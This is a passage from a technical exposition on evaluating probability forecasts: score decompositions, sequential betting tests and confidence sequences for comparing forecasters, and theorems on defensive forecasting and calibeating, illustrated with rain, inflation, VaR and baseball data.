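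Ruodu Wang, who helped develop the method, proposes basing the colours on a wealth curve for each bank instead of a count of exceptions. Green would mean no action, and the colour would change to yellow, orange and red as the curve crossed higher thresholds. Such a curve could also monitor ES forecasts, which counting exceptions cannot do, because a bank can have the expected number of exceptions and still lose far more on those days than it forecast.

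## Comparing forecasters by their scores

A bank that forecasts the long-run 99% quantile of its losses every day will have about the right number of exceptions, but its forecast will be the same on a calm day as in a crisis. To learn whether a forecast is useful, we have to compare its score with a rival's.

### What a mean score consists of

In the barometer example, one forecaster always says 30%, and another says 60% or 0% depending on the air pressure. Add a third who also reads the barometer but exaggerates, and says 80% or 10%. We can split each forecaster's mean score $\bar S$ by comparing it with two other scores. Let $\bar S^{C}$ be the score after recalibration, which replaces each stated value by the one that best fits the outcomes on the days when the forecaster stated it. Let $\bar S^{R}$ be the score of the best constant forecast. Then

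$$\bar S=\underbrace{(\bar S-\bar S^{C})}_{\text{miscalibration}}-\underbrace{(\bar S^{R}-\bar S^{C})}_{\text{discrimination}}+\underbrace{\bar S^{R}}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

| Forecaster | Mean squared error | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30% | 0.210 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 60% or 0% | 0.120 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 80% or 10% | 0.145 | 0.025 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

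A sceptic who knows the true probabilities needs only about 29 days to reject the hypothesis that the exaggerating forecaster is calibrated, but that forecaster is still more useful for planning outdoor events than the one who always says 30%.

The recalibrated forecast has to be estimated from data. Dimitriadis and Puke regress the outcomes on the forecasts with a straight line, fitted by minimising the same score that they decompose. The possible lines include one that leaves every forecast unchanged and all flat lines, so the fitted line scores at least as well as the original forecasts and the best constant. The estimates of miscalibration and discrimination therefore can't be negative. This would also be true of a flexible curve, but the curve would fit some of the noise and make a good forecast look miscalibrated.

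They propose tests of whether two forecasters are equally miscalibrated, or discriminate equally well. If both forecasters have some miscalibration, the estimated difference in miscalibration is approximately normal in large samples. If both are perfectly calibrated, it follows another distribution. Because nobody knows beforehand which case applies, the test rejects equal miscalibration only if the difference is significant by the normal approximation and at least one forecaster is detectably miscalibrated. The tests assume stationary data with limited dependence over time. The tests also need a sample size fixed in advance, since the regression uses the whole record.

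Testing the components of a score separately can reveal a difference that the total score hides. Dimitriadis and Puke compared one-year US inflation forecasts from a survey of professional forecasters and a survey of consumers, over 154 quarters up to 2020. The professionals' overall advantage was not significant (p = 0.284), but their advantage in discrimination was (p = 0.037). The test did not reject the hypothesis that the consumers' forecasts had no discrimination at all.

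A second application covers forecasts of the 99% VaR of S&P 500 futures on 3,617 days from 2008 to 2021. Historical simulation uses the 1% quantile of the last 250 daily returns. The GARCH model estimates the current volatility from past daily returns, and the HAR model estimates it from intraday prices.

| Model | Days with a loss beyond the VaR | Mean score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
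| Historical simulation | 1.3% | 5.11 | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| GARCH | 1.8% | 4.09 | 0.15 | 1.64 |
| HAR | 2.3% | 4.02 | 0.27 | 1.83 |

Historical simulation has by far the worst score of the three, yet it is the only one that a standard regression test of calibration does not reject. Recalibration would lower its score only to 5.04, but would lower HAR's to 3.75. A bank can correct miscalibration using its own record, but this adds no information that the forecast lacked.

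Dimitriadis and Puke see this as a serious shortcoming of banking regulation, which relies on calibration. That goes a little too far, because a calibration test that also uses the exceptions of the previous four days does reject historical simulation (p = 0.002). The problem is more with testing calibration using so little information.

### A bet that the rival scores better

To compare two forecasters while the record grows, we can return to betting. Let $p$ be the probability stated by an established forecaster and $q$ that of a rival, and let $d(y)=S(p,y)-S(q,y)$ be the difference in penalty, which is positive when the rival does better. Henzi and Ziegel test the hypothesis that the established forecaster is no worse in every round,

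$$\mathbb E[d(Y_t)\mid\mathcal F_{t-1}]\le0\quad\text{for every }t.$$

For the Brier score, $d(y)=(q-p)(2y-p-q)$. If $q>p$, the expected difference is at most zero exactly when the true probability is at most the midpoint $m=(p+q)/2$. The test therefore reduces to a bet on whether the true probability is above or below $m$.

The established forecaster's largest gain over the rival occurs when the event fails to happen, and dividing by it keeps the factor non-negative:

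$$E=1+\lambda\,\frac{d(y)}{|d(0)|}=1+\lambda\,\frac{y-m}{m},\qquad 0<\lambda\le1.$$

Henzi and Ziegel prove that every e-value whose mean exceeds 1 whenever the hypothesis is false has this form. The form is the identification bet against a forecast of $m$, restricted to one direction. As before, it is also the likelihood ratio of some probability $\eta$ above $m$ against $m$.

The boundary depends on the score. With $p=10\%$ and $q=50\%$, it is 30% for the Brier score and about 26.8% for the log score. If the true probability is 28%, the established forecaster is better by the Brier score and the rival is better by the log score. An evaluator can avoid choosing a score by testing whether $p$ is at least as good as $q$ under all proper scores. The boundary then moves to $p$, and the best bet is the ordinary likelihood ratio against $p$. This is a strict requirement, since $p$ fails it whenever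 the true probability is even slightly on the rival's side of $p$.

The sceptic still has to choose $\eta$. Setting $\eta = q$ means betting as if the rival were exactly right, and in Henzi and Ziegel's simulations this was clearly weaker than choosing a value between $m$ and $q$. Averaging the wealth over several such values also worked well. In the same simulations, with two equally good forecasters and 600 rounds, a t-test of the score difference at the 5% level rejected in 12% of runs when the evaluator also tested at rounds 150, 300 and 450.

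The sceptic may also bet only in rounds that meet some condition, such as a high forecast probability, as long as she knows before the outcome whether the condition holds. She then tests whether the rival is better in those rounds.

### Rain at four airports

Henzi and Ziegel compared forecasts of whether it would rain at the airports of Brussels, Frankfurt, London and Zurich, one to five days ahead. All the forecasts were statistical corrections of the same weather ensemble. One method, isotonic distributional regression, assumes only that more rain in the ensemble means more rain in reality. Another fits a logistic model whose spread depends on the spread of the ensemble, and a simplified version omits the ensemble's spread. Henzi and Ziegel fitted the models to half of about ten years of data and tested them on the other half, which had between 1,100 and 1,800 forecasts per airport.

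The sceptic bet that the simplified model was worse than each of the others. The table gives her final e-value for the one-day forecasts, followed by the p-value of the Diebold–Mariano test. This standard test divides the average score difference by its estimated standard error.

| Airport | Simplified model against isotonic regression | Simplified model against full model |
|---|---|---|
| Brussels | $5\times10^9$; 0.00001 | 130; 0.07 |
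| Frankfurt | $1.6\times10^{11}$; 0.02 | 2,400; 0.000003 |
| London | 15; 0.13 | 2.8; 0.37 |
| Zurich | 30,000; 0.006 | 62; 0.0003 |

The two methods mostly agree, but they differ sharply in the comparison with the full model at Brussels, where the e-value is 130 and the p-value is not significant. Henzi and Ziegel point out that the hypotheses differ, because the Diebold–Mariano test concerns only the average difference in scores, which was tiny (0.001, with a standard deviation of 0.03).

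One can say more precisely where the evidence came from. A p-value of 0.07 corresponds to an average difference about 1.5 standard errors above zero. A sceptic who had bet a constant multiple of the raw Brier difference could have earned at most about $e^{1.5^2/2}\approx3$. But Henzi and Ziegel set $\eta=0.25p+0.75q$, and with this choice the factor works out as

$$E=1+\frac{d(y)}{8\,m(1-m)}.$$

A given Brier difference thus counts for about 0.5 when the midpoint is 50%, 1.4 when it is 10%, and more than 12 when it is 1%. Nearly all of the evidence at Brussels must have come from this uneven weighting, which suggests that the full model's advantage was concentrated on days when rain was almost certain or almost ruled out. These weights are valid for testing the every-round hypothesis, because a forecaster who is never worse in any round cannot be worse under any weighting fixed in advance,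 but they would not be valid in a test of the plain average.

At longer horizons, where the sceptic divides her money among several accounts, the evidence is weaker. For the same two models at Zurich, five days ahead, the e-value was 2.4, while the p-value was 0.0002. The original article treated the average of those accounts as a supermartingale. Henzi and Ziegel (2022) withdrew this claim for horizons beyond one step in *Correction to: Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*. Their stopping rule already allowed for bets that were not yet settled, so the empirical results did not change.

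They also tested warnings of heavy rain, using only days when the forecast probability of exceeding a high threshold was at least 50%. At Brussels, the e-value against the simplified model was 3,703, based on 116 days. At the other three airports, the one-day forecasts gave no evidence that using the ensemble's spread improves the warnings, although one would expect the spread to matter most for heavy rain.

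### Better on average

A forecaster who is worse on one predictable kind of day already violates the every-round hypothesis. Henzi and Ziegel accept this and recommend their test for comparing a new method with an established one, where being better at least sometimes is a minimal requirement. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, object that for two unrelated forecasters we would rarely believe the hypothesis in the first place, so rejecting it tells us little. They test a weaker one, about the average expected difference up to each round,

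$$\Delta_t=\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^t\mathbb E[d_i\mid\mathcal F_{i-1}]\le0\quad\text{for every }t,$$

where $d_i$ is the score difference in round $i$.

A product of the earlier bets will not do here. If the forecaster is much better in summer and slightly worse in winter, she is ahead on average all year, and yet each winter bet against her has an expected factor above 1. Choe and Ramdas instead track the sum of the differences and correct it for its variability. They need the score differences to lie between $-c/2$ and $c/2$ for some known $c$, which is 2 for the Brier score. Let $\gamma_i$ be a prediction of $d_i$ made beforehand, such as the average of the past differences, and let $V_t=\sum_{i\le t}(d_i-\gamma_i)^2$. For any $\lambda$ with $0\le\lambda<1/c$, the process

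$$L_t=\exp\Big(\lambda\Big(\sum_{i\le t}d_i-t\Delta_t\Big)-\psi(\lambda)V_t\Big),\qquad \psi(\lambda)=\frac{-\log(1-c\lambda)-c\lambda}{c^2},$$

is a test supermartingale. The proof rests on the inequality $e^{\lambda x-\psi(\lambda)x^2}\le1+\lambda x$, which holds for every $x\ge-c$. With $x=d_i-\gamma_i$ and $\delta_i$ for the conditional mean of $d_i$, the right-hand side has mean $1+\lambda(\delta_i-\gamma_i)\le e^{\lambda(\delta_i-\gamma_i)}$. Dividing by this last term shows that each round multiplies $L_t$ by a factor with mean at most 1.

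The evaluator cannot compute $L_t$, because she does not know $\Delta_t$. But if the hypothesis is true, $\Delta_t$ is never positive, and leaving it out can only make the process smaller. Hence

$$\exp\Big(\lambda\sum_{i\le t}d_i-\psi(\lambda)V_t\Big)$$

is at most $L_t$ in every round, which makes it an e-process. It is usually not a supermartingale, since it can be expected to grow throughout the winter.

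The same inequality gives an estimate of the difference. By Ville's inequality, applied once in each direction, the interval

$$\frac1t\sum_{i\le t}d_i\ \pm\ \frac{\log(2/\alpha)+\psi(\lambda)V_t}{\lambda t}$$

contains $\Delta_t$ in all rounds at once with probability at least $1-\alpha$. A sequence of intervals with this guarantee is called a confidence sequence. The evaluator may look at it every day, and it shows how large the difference is as well as which forecaster is ahead.

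The method needs a known bound on the scores. For the Brier score, this means $\lambda$ must stay below ½, so at the 95% level the interval always extends more than $7.4/t$ to either side, even if the differences hardly vary. The log score has no bound, because the penalty grows without limit as the probability given to what happened approaches zero. For the log score, Choe and Ramdas offer rescaled scores and a confidence sequence that is valid only approximately. Henzi and Ziegel's bets avoid this problem because, for a yes-or-no event, the two forecasts fix both possible payoffs in advance.

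Choe and Ramdas's main application is baseball. They compared forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight with probabilities derived from Las Vegas betting odds for 25,165 major league games from 2010 to 2019. From roughly the 10,000th game on, the whole 95% interval for the average Brier difference favours the betting odds.

Comparing forecasters requires a long record because scores from a few games provide almost no evidence of who forecasts better. In the seven games of the 2019 World Series, the mean squared error was 0.295 for the betting odds and 0.302 for FiveThirtyEight. An imaginary Washington Nationals fan who gave the team at least a 60% chance in every game would have scored 0.274, and a constant forecast of 50% would have beaten all three with 0.25.

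### A year in which the two tests disagree

Suppose it rains on 20% of summer days and 80% of winter days, independently from day to day. Forecaster P says 20% in summer and 50% in winter. Forecaster Q says 80% all year. By the Brier score, P is better by 0.36 per day in summer, and Q is better by 0.09 per day in winter. The record has 182 summer days followed by 183 winter days.

| Hypothesis | True? | Expected time to reject at the 5% level |
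|---|---|---|
| P is no worse in every round | No | About 55 winter days |
| Q is no worse in every round | No | About 16 summer days |
| P is no worse on average | Yes | At most a 5% chance of ever rejecting |
| Q is no worse on average | No | About 42 summer days |

The first two rows assume that the sceptic bets the likelihood ratio of the true probability against the midpoint and tests P only in winter. If she also bet on Q in summer, each dry day would multiply her wealth by 0.4, and she would have almost nothing left by winter. The last row uses the e-process for the average with $\lambda=0.22$.

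An evaluator who ran only the every-round tests would conclude that each forecaster is sometimes worse than the other. This is true and useful to someone who can switch between them with the seasons, but someone who has to choose one forecaster for the whole year needs the average difference. At the end of the year, the 95% interval for P's average advantage is about 0.06 to 0.21.

The order of the seasons matters as well. If the record had started in winter, Q would have been ahead on average for the first 228 days, so the hypothesis that, at every date, P is no worse on average would be false. The e-process for the average would reach 20 after about 168 days, just before the end of winter. P would still finish the year far ahead. A rejection is therefore evidence about the average up to that day, and the confidence sequence is the better guide to which forecaster is ahead later.

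The weaker hypothesis also takes more data to reject. On the same winter days, the every-round test needs 55 days and the e-process 168, or about 120 with the best $\lambda$.

### Many forecasters

To identify which of several forecasters might be the best, Peter Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason proposed the model confidence set in 2011. This is a subset of the forecasters that contains the best ones with a chosen probability, and it is large when the data do not clearly distinguish them. Their version requires a fixed sample size. Sequential model confidence sets, which appeared in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* in 2026, extend the idea to a forecast record that keeps growing.

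We can build such a set from pairwise comparisons. For each forecaster $i$, let $E_i$ be the average of the e-processes against the claims that $i$ is no worse than each rival. If $i$ is no worse than any rival, $E_i$ is an e-process. We start with all $m$ forecasters and remove any whose $E_i$ reaches $k/\alpha$, where $k$ is the number still in the set.

Suppose that $m_0$ of the forecasters are no worse than any other. By Ville's inequality, the probability that $E_i$ ever reaches $m_0/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha/m_0$ for each of them, so the probability that this happens for at least one is at most $m_0\cdot\alpha/m_0=\alpha$. While all of them are in the set, $k$ is at least $m_0$, so the rule cannot remove the first of them unless this happens. The probability that the rule ever removes one of them is therefore at most $\alpha$.

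With ten forecasters and $\alpha=0.05$, the first removal requires $E_i=200$. If only one of the nine rivals is clearly better, the e-process against that rival must reach 1,800 on its own. This takes about two and a half times as long as reaching 20.

The set can become empty. In the year of P and Q, the every-round tests would correctly remove both forecasters, because neither is always at least as good as the other. An evaluator who wants the forecaster with the best average so far can use confidence sequences instead. She computes one for each of the 45 pairs at level $\alpha/45$, and on each date excludes any forecaster for whom an interval shows a rival ahead. The forecaster with the lowest average score to date always stays in, and a forecaster excluded in summer can return in winter. The threshold for a single pair is again 1,800, since $2\times45/0.05=1{,}800$.

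### Ratio tests on scores

All these tests can reject a claim, but none of them picks a method if the evidence stays weak. Frazier and Poskitt (2025), in *Sequential Scoring Rule Evaluation for Forecast Method Selection*, adapt Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which ends by choosing one of two hypotheses. They replace the likelihood ratio with a ratio based on the two methods' scores and prove that the procedure stops in finite time with probability one. Forecasters can re-estimate their models as data arrive, and the procedure applies to any elicitable functional, including functionals of non-binary outcomes. They report that in simulations it had more power than the usual tests in situations where those tests tend to fail.

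Errors are harder to control with a ratio of scores than with a likelihood ratio, because a likelihood ratio has mean 1 under the null hypothesis by construction and a ratio of scores need not. Suppose that one method always says 50%, its rival always says 60%, and the ratio is $\exp(2\sum d_i)$, where $d_i$ is the first method's Brier score minus the rival's on forecast $i$. The first method has the better expected score whenever the true probability is below 55%. If the true probability is 50%, the ratio still reaches 20, wrongly favouring the rival, with probability just under 5%. If the true probability is 54%, the chance of this error rises to about 54%. At 55% the methods are tied, and the ratio is certain to reach 20 eventually unless the test stops first at a lower boundary.

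Frazier and Poskitt obtain their error bounds by exponential tilting, a change of measure. In this example, tilting means finding the positive number $h$ for which $\mathbb E[e^{h d_i}]=1$. The product of the factors $e^{hd_i}$ is then a martingale, so by Ville's inequality the probability that the sum of the differences $d_i$ ever reaches $a$ is at most $e^{-ha}$. The number $h$ is 2.0 when the true probability is 50% and 0.4 when it is 54%, and it shrinks to zero as the methods' expected scores approach each other.

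A ratio test on scores can therefore guarantee a fixed error rate only under an assumption that keeps $h$ away from zero, such as a minimum gap between the forecasters relative to the variability of their score differences. The evaluator cannot verify such an assumption before seeing the data. The tests of Henzi and Ziegel and of Choe and Ramdas need no minimum gap, and when two forecasters are nearly equal, these tests will usually continue without reaching a conclusion.

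## Forecasters built to pass the test

Scores and bets treat the forecast as fixed. But a bank knows how its regulator tests it and may adapt its forecasts to the test. A forecaster who only wants to keep the sceptic's capital from growing can sometimes succeed without knowing anything about the outcomes.

Suppose a bank must forecast the 99% quantile of its daily loss. Each morning, with probability 1%, it states a figure below every possible loss, and otherwise a figure above every possible loss. The loss then exceeds the forecast on 1% of days, independently from day to day. A sceptic who sets her stakes using only the record of which past losses exceeded their forecasts faces a fair bet every day, although the forecasts are worthless. She can catch the bank by looking at the forecast before she bets, because the first low figure lets her multiply her wealth by up to 100.

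Her stake should therefore depend on the forecast. If the forecaster knows exactly how it depends, however, this may not help her either.

### A forecast that leaves nothing to bet on

Take daily forecasts of rain. Each day the sceptic first announces her stake $\lambda(p)$ for every probability $p$ that the forecaster might state. The forecaster then states $p$, and the outcome $y$ multiplies her wealth by $1+\lambda(p)(y-p)$. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, prove that if $\lambda$ is continuous, the forecaster can always keep this factor at or below 1, whether it rains or not. There are three cases:

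- If $\lambda(p)$ is positive for every $p$, the forecaster states 1. Since $y-1$ is 0 or $-1$, the sceptic cannot gain.
- If $\lambda(p)$ is negative for every $p$, the forecaster states 0. Since $y$ is 0 or 1, the sceptic again cannot gain.
- Otherwise $\lambda$ is zero somewhere, because a continuous function that takes both signs must cross zero in between (the intermediate value theorem). The forecaster states a probability where it is zero, and the factor is 1.

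The sceptic's wealth never rises, even if an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the weather.

Here are three rounds against a sceptic who looks for past errors near the current forecast $p$. She adds up the errors $y_i-p_i$, weighting each by $1-|p-p_i|$, and limits the total to between $-1$ and $1$ so that she never bets more than she has.

| Day | Stake if the forecast is 0 / 0.5 / 1 | Forecast | Outcome | Factor | Wealth |
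|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0.5 | rain | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 / 0.5 / 0.25 | 1 | dry | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 / 0 / −0.75 | 0.5 | rain | 1 | 0.75 |

On day 1 there are no past errors, so any forecast will do. The forecaster says 50% and it rains, an error of $+0.5$. The stake for day 2 is then $0.5(1-|p-0.5|)$, which is positive for every $p$, so the forecaster says 100%. Day 2 is dry, which adds an error of $-1$, and the stake for day 3 becomes $0.5(1-|p-0.5|)-p$. This is zero at 0.5, so the forecaster says 50%. It rains on day 3, and the stake for day 4 is zero at 0.75, a reasonable forecast after two wet days out of three.

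Every bet on a yes-or-no event implies a probability, and the stake is zero exactly when the forecast equals that probability. The forecaster can therefore pass the test by forecasting the probability implied by the sceptic's bet, so the quality of the forecasts depends on the sceptic. Vovk and colleagues used a smoother version of the same weights on 1,000 tosses of a simulated fair coin, and the forecasts were almost indistinguishable from a standard estimate based on the past frequency. When 1,000 zeros followed, the forecasts fell fairly quickly. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes the method as correcting past mistakes instead of predicting the future.

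If the sceptic checks only the average error, and so uses the same stake whatever the forecast, a forecaster can pass by saying 100% when it has rained more often than forecast so far and 0% when it has rained less often. The total error then never exceeds 1 in size, though the forecast may be completely wrong on any given day.

The argument extends to forecasts of a whole distribution. *Predictions as statements and decisions* gives a version by Akimichi Takemura for outcomes in a compact set, such as a bounded interval.

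### What randomising adds

If the sceptic's stake jumps as the forecast varies, there may be no forecast at which it is zero. Suppose she bets on rain when the forecast is below 50% and against it otherwise. If the weather responds to the forecast, so that it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%, she wins every day. Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, give stakes that double her money each day, so starting from 1 she passes 20 on the fifth day.

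The forecaster can escape by tossing a coin each day to choose between forecasts of 49% and 51%, as long as the weather does not depend on the toss. With stakes of 1 in either direction, rain gives the sceptic a gain of 0.51 or a loss of 0.49, which averages to a gain of 0.01. A dry day gives the same average. By moving the two forecasts closer together, the forecaster can make the sceptic's expected gain as small as desired. Vovk and Shafer prove that this kind of defence exists against any bounded stake function, so the probability that the sceptic's wealth ever reaches 20 is at most barely above 5%, the limit for a calibrated forecaster.

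This work builds on *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998), which shows that a forecaster who randomises can bring the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies arbitrarily close together on every sequence of outcomes. For any forecaster who does not randomise, the two disagree on some sequences.

The proof in *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) treats forecasting as a game against Nature over a fixed number of days. If Nature had to announce beforehand the probability of each sequence of outcomes, the forecaster could compute the chance of rain for each day, round it to the nearest multiple of, for example, 5%, and be nearly calibrated in a long enough game. By the minimax theorem, a player in a finite game who has a good answer to every announced random strategy also has a single random strategy that does as well against all of them. One randomised forecasting rule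 therefore works for every sequence of outcomes.

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, applied the same reasoning to tests in general. If a test reads $n$ forecasts and $n$ outcomes, and has probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ of passing a forecaster who states the true probabilities, whatever they are, then some randomised forecasting rule passes it with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ on every sequence of outcomes. "Reject if the wealth reaches 20 within 1,000 days" is such a test with $\varepsilon=0.05$, if the stakes depend only on forecasts and outcomes. Shmaya removed the restriction to finitely many days.

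The results differ in what they assume:

| Result | Tests it covers | Randomised forecasts? | What the outcome may depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vovk and colleagues | Continuous stakes, announced before each forecast | No | Everything, including the current forecast |
| Vovk and Shafer | Bounded stakes, announced before each forecast | Yes | Everything except the current random draw |
| Foster and Vohra | Comparison of stated probabilities with frequencies | Yes | Everything except the current random draw |
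| Sandroni | Any finite test that passes the truth, known from the start | Yes | Not the forecasts |

### What the sceptic can do about it

The stakes suggested by the table, which jump as the forecast changes, can defeat a forecaster who does not randomise, but only if the outcomes fall in just the wrong way for that forecaster. There is no reason to expect this of rain, which does not respond to the forecast. Such stakes do not help against a forecaster who randomises.

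A sceptic gains little by drawing her betting rule at random and keeping the draw secret if the forecaster knows the list of rules and the odds of each. The average wealth over the list, weighted by the odds, is the wealth of a single sceptic who splits her money among the rules. If the rules are continuous, the forecaster can keep that average at or below 1. The chance that the rule she drew has brought her to 20 is then at most 5%, and if each rule stops betting at 20, this bound applies to reaching 20 at any point in the record. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, prove a general theorem of this kind for randomly chosen tests that use only forecasts and outcomes. They also cite their earlier result that no forecaster can be prepared for all such tests at once. So a sceptic who invents a bet outside the list still has a chance, but no theorem guarantees that she will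 find a good one.

A sceptic does better with information the forecaster lacks. The defence works against stakes that depend on features such as air pressure only if the forecaster sees those features too. In the barometer example, the chance of rain is 60% on half of all days and zero on the rest. If only the sceptic can tell these days apart, her expected log wealth grows by at least 0.274 a day, however the forecaster chooses or randomises the forecasts. At that rate, she needs about 11 days to reach a wealth of 20. This calculation is for one example, and other features would help her only as far as they predict the outcome.

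Theorems also support comparing several forecasters when one of them knows the truth. As Foster and Vohra report in their review, Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart test whether each forecaster is calibrated given what the others say, and an ignorant forecaster cannot count on passing. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed that a simple comparison can identify the informed one of two experts within a fixed time. If no forecaster knows the truth, Olszewski and Sandroni proved that ignorant forecasters can still pass a comparative test, even without coordinating.

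Cheating is easy on ordinary betting tests with continuous stakes, where Vovk and colleagues found each forecast by halving an interval ten times. The minimax proof, by contrast, does not give a practical method. For ten days and forecasts in steps of 10%, the forecaster would have to randomise over $11^{1023}$ possible strategies. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) constructs a fast test that an ignorant forecaster can fool only by solving hard computational problems. The test treats the outcomes as a number followed by its factors, and fails anyone who gave a low probability to a correct factorisation that then appeared. Its protection depends on factoring being hard and on outcomes that encode factorisations, which daily rainfall does not do.

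Finally, the sceptic can ask for the whole model, including the probabilities it would have given if the outcomes had been different. Olszewski and Sandroni construct a test of such models that no randomising forecaster can be sure of passing. They do not claim that the test is likely to reject an ignorant forecaster, and they do not confidently recommend it.

### Beating a rival by its calibration error

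If anyone can be calibrated, calibration is more useful when added to someone else's knowledge. The forecaster who exaggerates the barometer's readings says 80% or 10% and has a mean squared error of 0.145, of which 0.025 is miscalibration. A rival without a barometer can wait for each forecast and state how often it has rained so far after that forecast. In the long run, the rival will say 60% instead of 80% and 0% instead of 10%, with a mean squared error of 0.12. Foster and Hart (2023) call this *calibeating*, which means scoring better than another forecaster by at least that forecaster's calibration error.

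The definition uses squared error. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) examines whether the guarantees carry over to other proper scores. If $K$ is the calibration error under the quadratic score, the calibration error under any bounded proper score is at most $M\sqrt K$, where $M$ measures how much that score can vary between forecasts. A forecaster whose quadratic calibration error shrinks to zero is therefore calibrated under every bounded proper score. The logarithmic score is unbounded, so the theorem does not cover it.

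Calibeating does not carry over in the same way. In an example of theirs, it rains on five of ten days, and two forecasters are perfectly calibrated:

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Mean squared error | Wrong guesses in 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 20% on five days (one wet), 80% on five days (four wet) | 0.16 | 2 |
| Challenger | 0% on two dry days, 100% on two wet days, 50% on six days (three wet) | 0.15 | 3 |

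The challenger has the lower squared error, but someone who only has to guess "wet" or "dry" each day makes fewer wrong guesses with the reference forecaster. The number of wrong guesses also corresponds to a bounded proper score. The reference forecaster is slightly better on the spherical score too, which Foster and Hart use, with 0.1754 against the challenger's 0.1757.

The weakness is visible on the three days when the reference forecaster said 20% and the challenger said 50%, all of which were dry. Foster and Hart show that the advantage carries over to every bounded proper score if the challenger is calibrated for each combination of the two forecasts. A sceptic can test for this calibration by letting her stake depend on both forecasts.

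### An ordinary forecaster

Most forecasters don't choose their forecasts to pass a test. A weather service runs a physical model without considering how an evaluator will bet, and an evaluator who tests archived forecasts can choose her betting rule after the service has issued them. The theorems show that some strategy could pass without knowing how the outcomes arise, but they don't make it likely that a model built for another purpose is such a strategy. They also don't weaken a rejection, because Ville's inequality holds whatever the forecaster's motives.

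The larger the reward for passing a test, the bigger the problem if ignorant forecasters can pass it. Olszewski and Sandroni describe a client who pays an expert in advance and fines the expert if a test rejects the forecasts. Let the fee be 1 and the fine 10. If an ignorant expert can pass with probability 95%, the contract is worth at least $1-0.05\times10=0.5$ to them, so it attracts people who know nothing.

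Many honest forecasters keep adjusting their probabilities to their own past errors, which is a mild form of defensive forecasting. If the evaluator's wealth then stays low for a long time, this may be due more to the adjustment than to the underlying model. The evaluator can bet using information that the adjustment ignores, or compare the forecaster's score with a rival's.

Such adjusted forecasts can still be useful. Foster and Hart prove that calibration is equivalent to a guarantee that people who act on the forecasts could not have gained in the long run by choosing a different fixed action whenever a particular probability came up. The guarantee covers any bounded payoffs and holds even if the forecaster knows nothing about the weather, but the forecasts may not distinguish wet days from dry ones.
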